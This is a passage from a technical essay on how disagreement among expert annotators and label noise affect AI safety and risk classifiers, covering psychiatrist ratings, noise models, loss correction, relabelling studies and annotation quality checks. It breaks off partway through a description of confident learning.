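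Much of this argument depends on the boundaries factor, whose rubric is flawed. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 begins with a "clear role statement". A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither level. C gave high marks only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which is close to the wording of level 4. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Some of A's scores may therefore be label errors under the agreed rubric, and the unclear wording may explain others.

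The interviews do suggest that A and C also disagree about what a chatbot should disclaim. A better test would replace the factor with two questions, whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it needs to. If the psychiatrists agreed on the first question but still disagreed on the second, different standards would be the likely cause.

Empathy and boundaries scores had a correlation of 0.90 for B but only 0.05 for C. The team takes this as a sign that the psychiatrists had different conceptual models of the factors, but C's near-constant score could also explain the low correlation, because it leaves little variation to correlate.

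The negative alpha is also easy to misread, because alpha counts a difference in average severity as disagreement. If one annotator gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had distinguished between the replies. The psychiatrists' averages on boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. The ICC for the same ratings was slightly positive, which is possible only if their scores tended on average to rise and fall together across replies. Jafari and colleagues note that alpha's confidence interval lies entirely below zero, and that C's interview explains the low scores. Both points support a real difference in strictness, but they do not show that C disliked the replies that A liked best. The difference in strictness still matters to a developer, because a classifier trained on C's labels would flag far more replies than one trained on A's.

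One argument that C has a coherent outlook seems to rest on a misreading of the scale. The paper treats high scores on the harm factors as meaning more harm, and concludes from C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood that C, of all the annotators, saw the most danger in the replies. But in the rubric a severity of 5 means no foreseeable harm, so on that scale C saw the least danger, while also giving the replies the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries.

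The harm averages also limit the study's usefulness to developers of risk classifiers. All three psychiatrists averaged between 3.94 and 4.73 on severity, so they considered few replies seriously harmful. With so little variation in harm, the ICC will be low even if the annotators are careful, much as kappa is low when harm is rare. Most of the factors also measure quality rather than harm. Two psychiatrists who give a reply a 4 and a 5 differ on the scale, but both might pass it if they had to choose between "safe" and "harmful". The team argues that safety classifiers would inherit the contested judgements, since suicide and self-harm were among the topics with the most disagreement. But the psychiatrists never gave a binary verdict, so nobody knows how much they would have differed on one. The team has released the ratings, so a developer could at least choose a cut-off on the severity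 scale and count how often the three psychiatrists' ratings fall on different sides of it.

With only three annotators, one person's habits can also shape every result. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this, so they claim only that qualified experts can disagree this much, and they ask for more panels before anyone generalises. That claim holds up well, because even with boundaries left out, seven factors have an ICC below 0.30. The claim that the disagreement is principled has weaker support. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the data don't show whether a rating reflects a stable standard or a slip. The interviews came after the ratings, and people may construct reasons for what they have already done. A and C probably hold different standards about disclaimers, but the cause of disagreement on the other factors is uncertain.

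### OpenAI's clinicians and the problem of comparison

The clinicians who worked with OpenAI appear to agree much more, at 71% to 77%. In October 2025 the company reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance. They judged each reply desirable or undesirable, and OpenAI called their reliability "fair".

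The 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians can't be compared directly with the ICC of 0.295, because the percentage includes agreement by chance and the ICC depends on how varied the replies are.

Even the agreement percentages are not comparable, because the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues chose among five scores, while OpenAI's clinicians chose between two verdicts. Pairs of psychiatrists gave exactly the same score in 32% to 38% of comparisons. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 5, their exact agreement would be 0%, but if the developer counted every score above 3 as desirable, their agreement would be 100%.

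OpenAI published neither a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as kappa, nor the share of replies that its clinicians found undesirable, on which kappa depends heavily. Agreement of 71% to 77% would mean a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician rejected half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each rejected a fifth. The published percentages could therefore reflect anything from slight to moderate agreement.

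The question clinicians are asked also matters. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early trial of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations, with at least three rating each one. Their ratings matched 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% on whether it took appropriate action. Clinicians may find it easier to agree on whether a chatbot noticed a danger than on what it should have done about it. If so, a classifier that only detects suicidal users would get more consistent labels than one that judges replies to them. The gap could also come from differences in how often the clinicians used each rating.

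### Asking the same annotator again

A developer can separate unstable labels from stable ones by giving annotators some of their old cases again, after enough time for them to forget their answers. Suppose that one psychiatrist would label a certain conversation "harmful" with probability p₁ on any reading, and a colleague with probability p₂. Two independent readings by the same person differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The two colleagues differ from each other with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average disagreement within annotators from the disagreement between them leaves

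between − within = (p₁ − p₂)²

The lasting difference between two raters is zero if they have the same tendency to assign each label, however inconsistent they are. If two psychiatrists disagree on 24% of conversations, and each contradicts their own earlier label on 10%, then 10 of the 24 percentage points come from each psychiatrist's inconsistency and 14 from lasting differences between them.

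Instability can be large even among specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that instability could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance in HealthBench, but this remains a guess until physicians judge the same cases twice.

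Slips and ambiguous cases both produce unstable labels, so asking an annotator to label the same item again cannot distinguish them. An annotator who sees the two answers side by side can usually say which it was. Someone who has misread the rubric will misread it again and give a stable label. Missing context can also produce stable differences between annotators, because they fill the gap with assumptions. Psychiatrist B remarked that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and may imagine different people. The developer needs the annotators' reasons to tell these causes apart.

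### Having annotators judge each other's reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected such reasons for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

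The annotators stood by 88.6% of their reasons. Of the 878 different labels given to the 500 pairs, 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the team kept only labels whose reasons the original annotators still accepted, and to 0.69 when it kept only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because discarding labels that most colleagues reject necessarily increases agreement. Variation remained in both cases, with an average of 1.50 labels per pair after the annotators' own review and 1.28 after their colleagues' review. The original disagreement therefore included both errors and defensible readings.

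The team also tested ways to find the errors without asking the annotators who made them. When it ranked the labels by how few colleagues had accepted the reasons given for them, 47 of the top 100 were errors. GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label found 35, and random selection would have found about 15. A few trained colleagues did better than a large crowd. But more than half of the labels they doubted most were not errors, so their objections are a better reason to return a label to its annotator than to overwrite it.

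The method is also biased by how willing annotators are to withdraw their own labels. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item from the habits of annotators. They found that the rate of withdrawal depended almost entirely on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. They estimated that a typical annotator withdrew about 7% of labels, and that one who was a standard deviation more self-critical withdrew about 21%. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that a confident psychiatrist's mistakes could be taken for genuine disagreement.

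Chew and colleagues also found that certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasons more readily than other pairs did. We would expect this pattern if the annotators belonged to different schools of thought, but Chew and colleagues warn that it would also appear if some annotators had learned from the same guidelines or shared a shortcut, or if the panel mixed specialists with novices. Similarly, the consistent differences among the three psychiatrists are evidence of different philosophies, but not proof.

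To apply the procedure to risk labels, a developer would ask two psychiatrists to each write a sentence on why a conversation does or does not need escalation, then show both sentences to both psychiatrists some weeks later. The developer would need to respond very differently to "The user has a plan" than to "I missed the message about the pills," which admits an error. The evidence so far comes from a language task, and the second round would be expensive because it takes more of the specialists' time.

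### Inferring an annotator's policy from the labels

Written reasons cost time, and people do not always know why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's implicit rules from labels that already exist, using what they call annotator policy models. GPT-4o went through a public safety dataset and listed words and phrases relevant to safety, which the team condensed into 483 concepts such as "ammunition". An embedding model, which turns texts into numbers that reflect their meaning, then marked which concepts each text contained. Finally, the team fitted a small model to each annotator's labels. In one version, the probability that the annotator calls a text unsafe is

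p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_c w_c x_c)))

Here x_c is 1 if concept c is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight w_c cannot be negative, so a concept can only make a text look more dangerous. Another version learns rules, such as "a text is unsafe if it contains both concept A and concept B". The annotators' models draw on the same list of concepts, so a developer can compare two models and see which concepts or rules only one of them uses.

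The team tested the method mainly on LLM annotators. On texts about drugs and weapons, the small models predicted the labels of five LLMs with 71% to 83% accuracy. In another test, the team told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules unique to each copy's small model concerned the topic that copy still treated as dangerous, so the method recovered the difference the team had introduced.

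It then applied the method to human ratings of the 350 chatbot conversations used in the Google simulations, and compared each person's rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. Some people called a reply unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered well. They had judged the whole exchange instead of only the reply, which clearer instructions would fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so its owner needs to decide whether they are safe.

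The team also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot was encouraging and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The team does not claim that age caused the difference. A majority vote would hide such a difference, and retraining the raters would be the wrong response if the difference reflects their values.

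The method needs no extra work from annotators, but it can only find rules that its list of concepts can express. It also shows what annotators disagree about but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. If the list included a suitable concept, the method would probably detect that psychiatrist C marks down replies without an AI disclaimer and that A does not. Someone would still have to ask A whether they had overlooked that part of the rubric or rejected it.

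## What wrong labels do to the trained classifier

Some wrong labels will reach the training data even when a developer collects labels carefully. Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the target labels, which are the ones the developer wants the classifier to reproduce. When experts genuinely disagree, the target depends on which standard the developer chooses. The damage to the classifier depends on how many labels are wrong and in which direction, but most of all on whether the errors follow a pattern.

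### Three kinds of label noise

Noise is symmetric if annotators are equally likely to mislabel every example, harmful or safe. A pharmacist who clicks the wrong button on a random 5% of replies produces symmetric noise.

Noise is class-dependent if the probability of an error depends on the true category. Two rates describe it: ρ₁, the share of harmful examples that annotators label safe (missed harms), and ρ₀, the share of safe examples that they label harmful (false alarms). Annotators who skim long conversations will probably produce more missed harms than false alarms. An annotator who has to tick every type of harm in a text may also forget one. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats such omissions as class-dependent noise with a ρ₀ of zero.

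Noise is case-dependent if the probability of an error also varies with the text, for example because annotators misread slang. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) think it reasonable to assume that human annotators make more errors near the decision boundary, where cases are hard. Experts' errors are probably almost always case-dependent, but the simpler kinds of noise are easier to calculate with.

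### How noise moves the decision boundary

Let η be the true probability that a conversation of a certain kind is harmful. A "harmful" label can arise in two ways. The conversation is harmful and the annotator notices, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η, or it is safe and the annotator raises a false alarm, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η). The probability q of a "harmful" label is the sum:

q = (1 − ρ₁)η + ρ₀(1 − η) = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)η + ρ₀

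Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived this relation for class-dependent noise, and Menon and colleagues showed that it also holds when the two error rates vary from text to text. Training with cross-entropy moves the classifier's predictions towards q, the probability that a conversation is labelled harmful, because the labels don't directly show η, the probability that it is harmful. The two error rates must add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, q equals ρ₀ for every conversation and the labels carry no information about harm.

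With symmetric noise at rate ρ, the formula becomes q = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, and q is above 0.5 exactly when η is. If 20% of labels are wrong, a conversation with a true probability of 0.9 gets a q of 0.74, and one with a true probability of 0.1 gets 0.26. The classifier is less confident, but its classifications at a threshold of 0.5 do not change.

Missed harms do change the verdicts. If annotators miss 30% of harms and raise no false alarms, q is 0.7η, so it reaches 0.5 only when η reaches 0.71. The classifier will pass every conversation with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.71. In general, a threshold of 0.5 on the noisy scale corresponds to a true probability of

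η = (0.5 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Menon and colleagues prove that symmetric noise is harmless only at a threshold of one half. This matters for suicide risk, where a company may want to act at a much lower probability. If the company sets the threshold at 0.2 and 10% of labels are wrong, the classifier flags conversations with a true probability above 0.125. At a threshold of 0.1, it would flag almost everything, because the probability of a positive label never falls below 0.1.

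Class-dependent noise preserves the ranking of conversations, because q always rises with η. A developer with a small set of carefully checked conversations can therefore undo much of the damage by moving the threshold. In the example with 30% missed harms, the right threshold is 0.35. A broad class of case-dependent noise, in which errors concentrate near the boundary, also preserves the ranking.

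### When harm is rare

Suppose a company labels 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its annotators miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They therefore correctly flag 90 harmful conversations and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 288 "harmful" labels (31%) are correct, even though 98% of all labels are.

For rare harms, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the "harmful" labels far more than catching the remaining harms does. If the annotators caught every harm but still flagged 2% of safe conversations, 34% of the "harmful" labels would be correct. If they still missed 10% of harms but flagged only 0.2% of safe conversations, 82% would be correct.

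### Random errors and shared habits

A classifier could still learn the right verdicts from these labels if the errors were random. With ρ₁ at 0.10 and ρ₀ at 0.02, the threshold formula gives 0.48/0.88, or 0.55, close to one half. The false alarms outnumber the true ones, but they affect only 2% of the 9,900 safe conversations.

Correct labels can outweigh a few wrong ones on similar messages. Suppose the training data contains 100 nearly identical harmless messages and annotators have labelled two of them harmful. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of harm and y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Each of the 98 correct labels therefore pushes the prediction down by an amount proportional to p, and each of the two wrong labels pushes it up by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The total pushes balance at p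 = 0.02, so the classifier predicts that all 100 messages are safe.

Now suppose that all 198 false alarms come from one habit. The annotators flag 90% of the 220 conversations in which a user is mourning someone who died by suicide, although the rubric calls these conversations safe. The overall false-alarm rate is still 2%, but within this group, training moves the classifier's predicted probability of harm toward p = 0.90. A classifier that learns this pattern will flag all 220 conversations along with the 100 harmful ones, so its precision will be 31%. Ten times as many labels from the same annotators would not correct the error and would make the classifier more confident in it.

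Menon and colleagues show that case-dependent errors don't change which classifier is best at a threshold of one half, provided that on any given text annotators are equally likely to err in both directions and err less than half the time. The mourning habit violates this condition because annotators mislabel 90% of the group.

Even under that condition, noise makes learning harder. Menon and colleagues measure how far a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. This excess can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on true labels as on noisy ones, where ρ is the highest rate of labeling errors for any text. That factor is 1.25 when ρ is 10% and 5 when it is 40%. A developer with noisier labels therefore needs more of them.

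*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured how much random label noise language models tolerate. The study flipped a share of the labels in a set of reviews marked positive or negative, then fine-tuned three models on those reviews. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
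| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 20% of the training labels flipped, no model lost more than four points, but at 40% Qwen2 did little better than random guessing. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so random variation probably moves these results by a few points. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the reviews made almost no difference.

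Real annotation errors are likely to harm the classifier more than these random flips. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier experiment in which BERT, an older language model, was robust to artificial noise but lost substantially more accuracy under realistic noise, where the errors depend on the case.

### Memorising wrong labels

Errors cancel only if the model gives similar texts similar probabilities. A large model can also memorise individual examples, including those with wrong labels.

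In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which were labelled with a wrong answer. After about 4,000 training steps, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen those correct answers. After about 5,000 steps they began to reproduce the wrong answers, and by the end they had memorised nearly all of them. They still solved new sums almost perfectly. Even for memorised sums, the team could often read the correct answer from the models' middle layers, and the wrong answer replaced it only near the output.

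This order of events suggests that a developer should stop training before the model starts to memorise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work in which BERT showed a similar sequence during fine-tuning. But models do not always learn the rule first. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones, larger models memorised faster than smaller ones, and accuracy on new problems improved much later. Stopping early would have produced a model that had memorised its training data without learning the rule. Accuracy on carefully checked examples outside the training data is a better guide to when to stop than a fixed number of steps.

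Memorising wrong labels may also do more harm in a risk classifier than in a model trained on addition, where thousands of correct sums support the same rule. A training set might contain only one reply that tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner. If a physician has mislabelled that reply as safe, there are no similar examples with correct labels to counter the mistake, and the classifier may label similar replies safe too.

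Developers can limit memorisation by training fewer parameters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites evidence that LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, generally resists label noise better than full fine-tuning. The study's own results are less clear, because GPT-2, the only model fine-tuned in full for the main comparison, resisted the noise better than Qwen2.

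### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows ρ₁ and ρ₀ can change the loss so that class-dependent errors cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues start from the ordinary losses, L_H for a "harmful" label and L_S for a "safe" one, and look for corrected losses C_H and C_S. A truly harmful example gets the label "harmful" with probability 1 − ρ₁ and "safe" with probability ρ₁. Its average corrected loss should equal L_H, and the same reasoning applies to safe examples:

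(1 − ρ₁)·C_H + ρ₁·C_S = L_H

(1 − ρ₀)·C_S + ρ₀·C_H = L_S

Solving the two equations gives

C_H = [(1 − ρ₀)·L_H − ρ₁·L_S] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

C_S = [(1 − ρ₁)·L_S − ρ₀·L_H] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Suppose again that annotators miss 30% of harms and raise no false alarms, and that the model gives the blood-thinner reply a 0.20 probability of harm. The ordinary loss is 1.61 if the label is "harmful" and 0.22 if it is "safe". The corrected loss for "harmful" is (1.61 − 0.3 × 0.22)/0.7, or 2.20, and the loss for "safe" stays at 0.22. Since the reply is harmful, annotators label it "harmful" 70% of the time and "safe" 30% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 1.61, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

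Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler correction, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 + ρ₁ − ρ₀)/2 for "harmful" labels and by (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2 for "safe" ones. In the example these weights are 0.65 and 0.35, so a "harmful" label counts nearly twice as much as a "safe" one. "Harmful" labels get more weight because some of the "safe" labels are missed harms.

Neither correction makes up for a lack of data. On a dataset of 270 heart patients, the corrected loss reached 83% accuracy when 20% of the labels in each category were wrong, but only 57% when 40% were. In tests on six small datasets, its accuracy usually stayed close to the original level even when it was given the wrong label-error rates.

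The proof by Natarajan and colleagues also assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. As the predicted probability of harm approaches 1, L_S grows without limit, and C_H subtracts a multiple of it. A large model that memorises a "harmful" label can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

### Estimating the error rates

Developers rarely know ρ₁ and ρ₀, but they can sometimes estimate them from the noisy labels alone. By the formula for q, the probability of a "harmful" label is never below ρ₀ or above 1 − ρ₁. If a well-fitted model never predicts less than 0.02, even for messages about the weather, ρ₀ is probably about 2%. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) uses such bounds to estimate the rates. The method needs some cases that are almost certainly safe and some almost certainly harmful. A model that has memorised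 its labels would also give misleading probabilities.

Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, estimate the noise from agreement between annotators instead. In the simplest case, two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, every wrong category is equally likely, and the C categories are equally common. Their error rate is then

error rate = (1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ)

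With two categories, a kappa of 0.64 implies that each annotator gets 10% of labels wrong. A developer could use that rate in the corrected loss.

The formula overestimates annotators' error rate when harm is rare, because kappa falls as harm gets rarer even if annotators are just as accurate. If 5% of messages are harmful and annotators mislabel 10% of messages, the formula gives an error rate of 25%. Bucarelli and colleagues also have a method that uses the whole table of agreements, but it works only if categories that annotators confuse with each other are equally common. Both methods also miss errors that come from annotators' shared habits, because these errors do not lower agreement.

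The gains in practice have been small. The team used its estimates to build soft labels for tweets by British politicians, each labelled by at least three people. A classifier trained on these soft labels was 84.0% accurate, compared with 83.3% for one trained on majority votes, but repeated runs varied by about two or three percentage points.

### Relabelling WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested how new labels affect a risk classifier, using WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts labelled safe or harmful. To find difficult prompts, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, then selected prompts from the rest that the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

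Six university students labelled the selected prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, a student wrote a sentence describing the user's intent and chose one of four levels from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The team later merged the levels into safe and harmful. The finished set has 1,275 prompts.

The students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among other prompts (7.0%). Adversarial prompts disguise a request, for example as fiction or research.

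The team then trained a classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels and kept everything else fixed. A large model wrote reasoning to support each label, and a smaller model learned to reproduce the reasoning and the label. The smaller model's average F1 on held-out benchmarks was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. It rose to 0.822 when the training data also included the students' intent sentences.

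A gain of 0.011 is small for a change to more than a quarter of the labels, partly because this round of training had little effect to begin with. The smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 0.802 without fine-tuning, so training on the original labels had not improved it. The 27.5% also applies only to borderline prompts, whose labels mainly affect verdicts near the decision boundary, while benchmarks also contain many clear cases. And because the labels changed in both directions, the share marked harmful rose by only 2.9 percentage points, which does little to move the boundary overall.

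The students' labels were also noisy, with a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that more than one student had labelled. If the students called about half of these prompts harmful, two students would have disagreed on about 22.5% of the prompts they both labelled. Replacing one student's labels with another's would therefore have changed nearly as many labels as replacing the original labels did. Many of the changes probably reflected different readings of unclear prompts, and only some can have corrected plain mistakes.

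The gain may even be due to chance. In another experiment, Ferrao and colleagues trained a model ten times on different samples of generated examples, and its average F1 had a standard deviation of 0.010. They conclude that the students' labels are better for training than the originals. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.011 is weak evidence for it. The comparison also doesn't show how much a classifier would gain if experts corrected clear errors, such as a dangerous dose that a lay annotator had accepted.

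### Errors inherited from LLM-written labels

When a language model writes the labels, its errors are likely to follow a pattern, because the same model judges every example. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on four datasets, using either the datasets' own labels or labels written by Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

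On film reviews, training on the LLM labels lowered accuracy by less than one point. The drop was much larger on a set of tweets that separates hate speech from merely offensive language. Macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, fell from 75.2 to 65.2 with labels from the smaller LLM and to 56.5 with labels from the larger one. Accuracy fell less, from 91.1% to 86.9% and 83.9% respectively. Lu and Smith found that the LLMs and the classifiers trained on their labels both did worst on rare categories, and in a risk classifier the rare category is usually the harmful one.

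More LLM labels help only up to a point. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_LLM) + E[KL(P_LLM ‖ P_model)]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P is the true distribution of labels for a text, P_LLM is the distribution of the LLM's labels, and P_model is the distribution the classifier predicts. More training data brings the classifier's predictions closer to the LLM's labels without making those labels more accurate.

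The classifiers trained on LLM labels were also less stable. When Lu and Smith repeated the training five times on the tweets' own labels, 88.5% of predictions were the same in every run. The figure was 77.5% with labels from the larger LLM and 47.4% with labels from the smaller one.

Human labels recovered some of the lost performance. Using them to replace the labels about which the larger LLM was least certain raised macro-F1 on the tweets only from 56.5 to 61.4. Lu and Smith also prompted the LLM several times with different examples and used human labels wherever its answer changed. This raised macro-F1 to 74.1, close to the 75.2 reached with the original labels, but predictions were no more stable than before. This method can't catch an error that the LLM makes every time.

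Both LLMs are weak by current standards. A better one would make fewer errors, but the classifier would still learn its remaining bias. A majority vote among three LLMs, as in *ExpGuard*, removes mistakes that only one of them makes but keeps those that at least two share.

### Errors in the test set

Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured accuracy even if the classifier itself is good. Suppose there are two categories, the classifier is right on a share a of the examples, and a share e of the test labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. The classifier matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

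measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%, one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. The 95% classifier makes half as many errors as the 90% classifier, but on this test it seems to make only about a fifth fewer.

The distortion is much worse when harm is rare. Suppose the company uses its 10,000 conversations as a test set, where 100 are harmful but 288 are labeled harmful. A perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 harmful ones, and 90 of these are labeled harmful. Its measured precision is therefore 90%, its measured recall is 31% (90/288), and its measured F1 is 0.46.

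If the false alarms come from the annotators' habit of flagging mourners, the wrong classifier will also score higher on the test. The classifier that learned this habit flags 320 conversations, including all 288 that the annotators labelled harmful. Its measured F1 is 0.95, although more than two thirds of the conversations it flags are safe. A developer who takes training and test labels from the same annotators runs this risk. *ExpGuard* reduces it by using different annotators for the two sets.

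Some test labels are debatable but not clearly wrong. Ferrao and colleagues examined the errors their basic fine-tuned classifier made on three datasets and found that all three improved versions still made about 30% of them. In one case, a user asked for "hot" truth-or-dare tasks for a party. The annotators had labelled the prompt safe, but all four classifiers flagged it. In another, a user claiming to be a civil engineer asked how to bring down a huge old structure. The annotators had labelled the prompt harmful, but all four classifiers treated it as a request for a demolition guide and labelled it safe. Ferrao and colleagues admit that this interpretation is "not obviously incorrect".

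## Checking annotations before they reach the model

Correcting the loss cannot remove a bias that annotators share, so developers also look for wrong labels before training starts. Most checks take experts' time. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the cost of having one Rwandan clinician review one answer to a medical question at $9.17. At that price, labeling 2,000 conversations once each would cost about $18,300. The review covered eleven criteria, so a single label might cost less, but an American psychiatrist would probably charge more.

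### Before labelling starts

In a pilot, a few experts independently label perhaps 50 cases using a draft rubric and note where it gives no clear answer. This catches vague definitions and missing categories while they are still easy to fix. It often misses rare situations, because one that arises in 1% of conversations has a 61% chance of not appearing among 50 random ones. With three experts, the pilot requires 150 judgements, which cost about $1,400, plus time for discussion.

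LLMs can do some of the checking first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used annotation tasks from 14 papers, found that agreement between LLMs and humans closely tracked agreement among humans. Crowd workers also disagreed more on texts where the LLMs had disagreed. A developer could therefore have several LLMs apply a draft rubric and ask the experts to discuss the cases where the LLMs disagree, although this would miss any case that all the LLMs misread in the same way.

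A qualification test screens candidates on cases with settled answers. It catches people who lack the knowledge or have misunderstood the rubric. A medical licence doesn't rule out either problem. But short tests are unreliable. If the pass mark is 17 out of 20, a candidate who labels 90% of cases correctly passes 87% of the time, but one who labels 75% correctly still passes 23% of the time. The test also can't predict who will get careless after three weeks, and it requires 20 judgements from every candidate, including those who fail.

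In a calibration session, annotators label the same practice cases and discuss their differences. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a protocol for a study in Rwanda, has 12 general practitioners each review 10 simulated cases before they start. Such sessions catch different readings of the rubric but don't remove differences in professional standards. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues still disagreed widely after one. The developer should record everyone's labels before the discussion, because junior annotators may defer to a senior one.

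### While the experts label

Gold items are cases with settled answers that the developer mixes into the ordinary work to find annotators who have become careless or drifted from the rubric. Cases with settled answers are usually easier than average, so an annotator's score on gold items probably overstates their accuracy on the rest. Gold items also don't reveal mistakes that the annotator shares with the people who settled the answers. If one item in 20 is gold, annotators spend 5% of their time on gold items, and several experts must first agree on each answer.

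Blind double labelling catches mistakes that only one annotator makes. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 10% of conversations, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is wrong on 18% of conversations, and the developer can see that the labels differ. Both are wrong on 1%, where the labels agree and the developer can't see the mistake. If the errors all came from a shared habit, both annotators would mislabel the same 10% of conversations, and all of those mistakes would go unnoticed. The second set of labels costs as much as the first.

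An adjudicator then settles the cases where the first two annotators disagree. If the adjudicator is also right 90% of the time, a tenth of the 18% of conversations in dispute still get the wrong label, and the final error rate is 2.8%. A majority vote of three annotators has the same error rate but needs three labels per conversation instead of an average of 2.18. Adjudication can't catch mistakes on which the first two annotators agreed, and in a genuine disagreement it imposes the adjudicator's standard.

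Some teams let annotators resolve their own disagreements. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two experts discuss their disagreements over 222 examples, which raised their agreement from 76% to 93%. The increase doesn't show how often the expert who changed a label had been wrong.

Repeat items are old cases that an annotator labels again. They reveal unstable labels and gradual changes in the annotator's standards, but not a misreading that the annotator makes consistently. Like gold items, they take up 5% of the work if they make up one item in 20.

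Finally, a senior expert can spot-check finished labels at random. This can catch errors that every earlier check missed, including those caused by habits the annotators share, provided the checker doesn't have the same habits. But even if the checker finds no errors in a sample of 150 labels, the true error rate could still be 2%. Among 10,000 conversations, that would mean 200 wrong labels, which is a lot if only 100 conversations are harmful. The developer should therefore sample the "harmful" and "safe" labels separately.

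### Confident learning

An algorithm can suggest which labels deserve a second look. The best-known method comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, and compares each label with a model's prediction:

1. Divide the labelled examples into, say, four parts. Train a model on three parts and use it to predict the fourth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A model that had trained on a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
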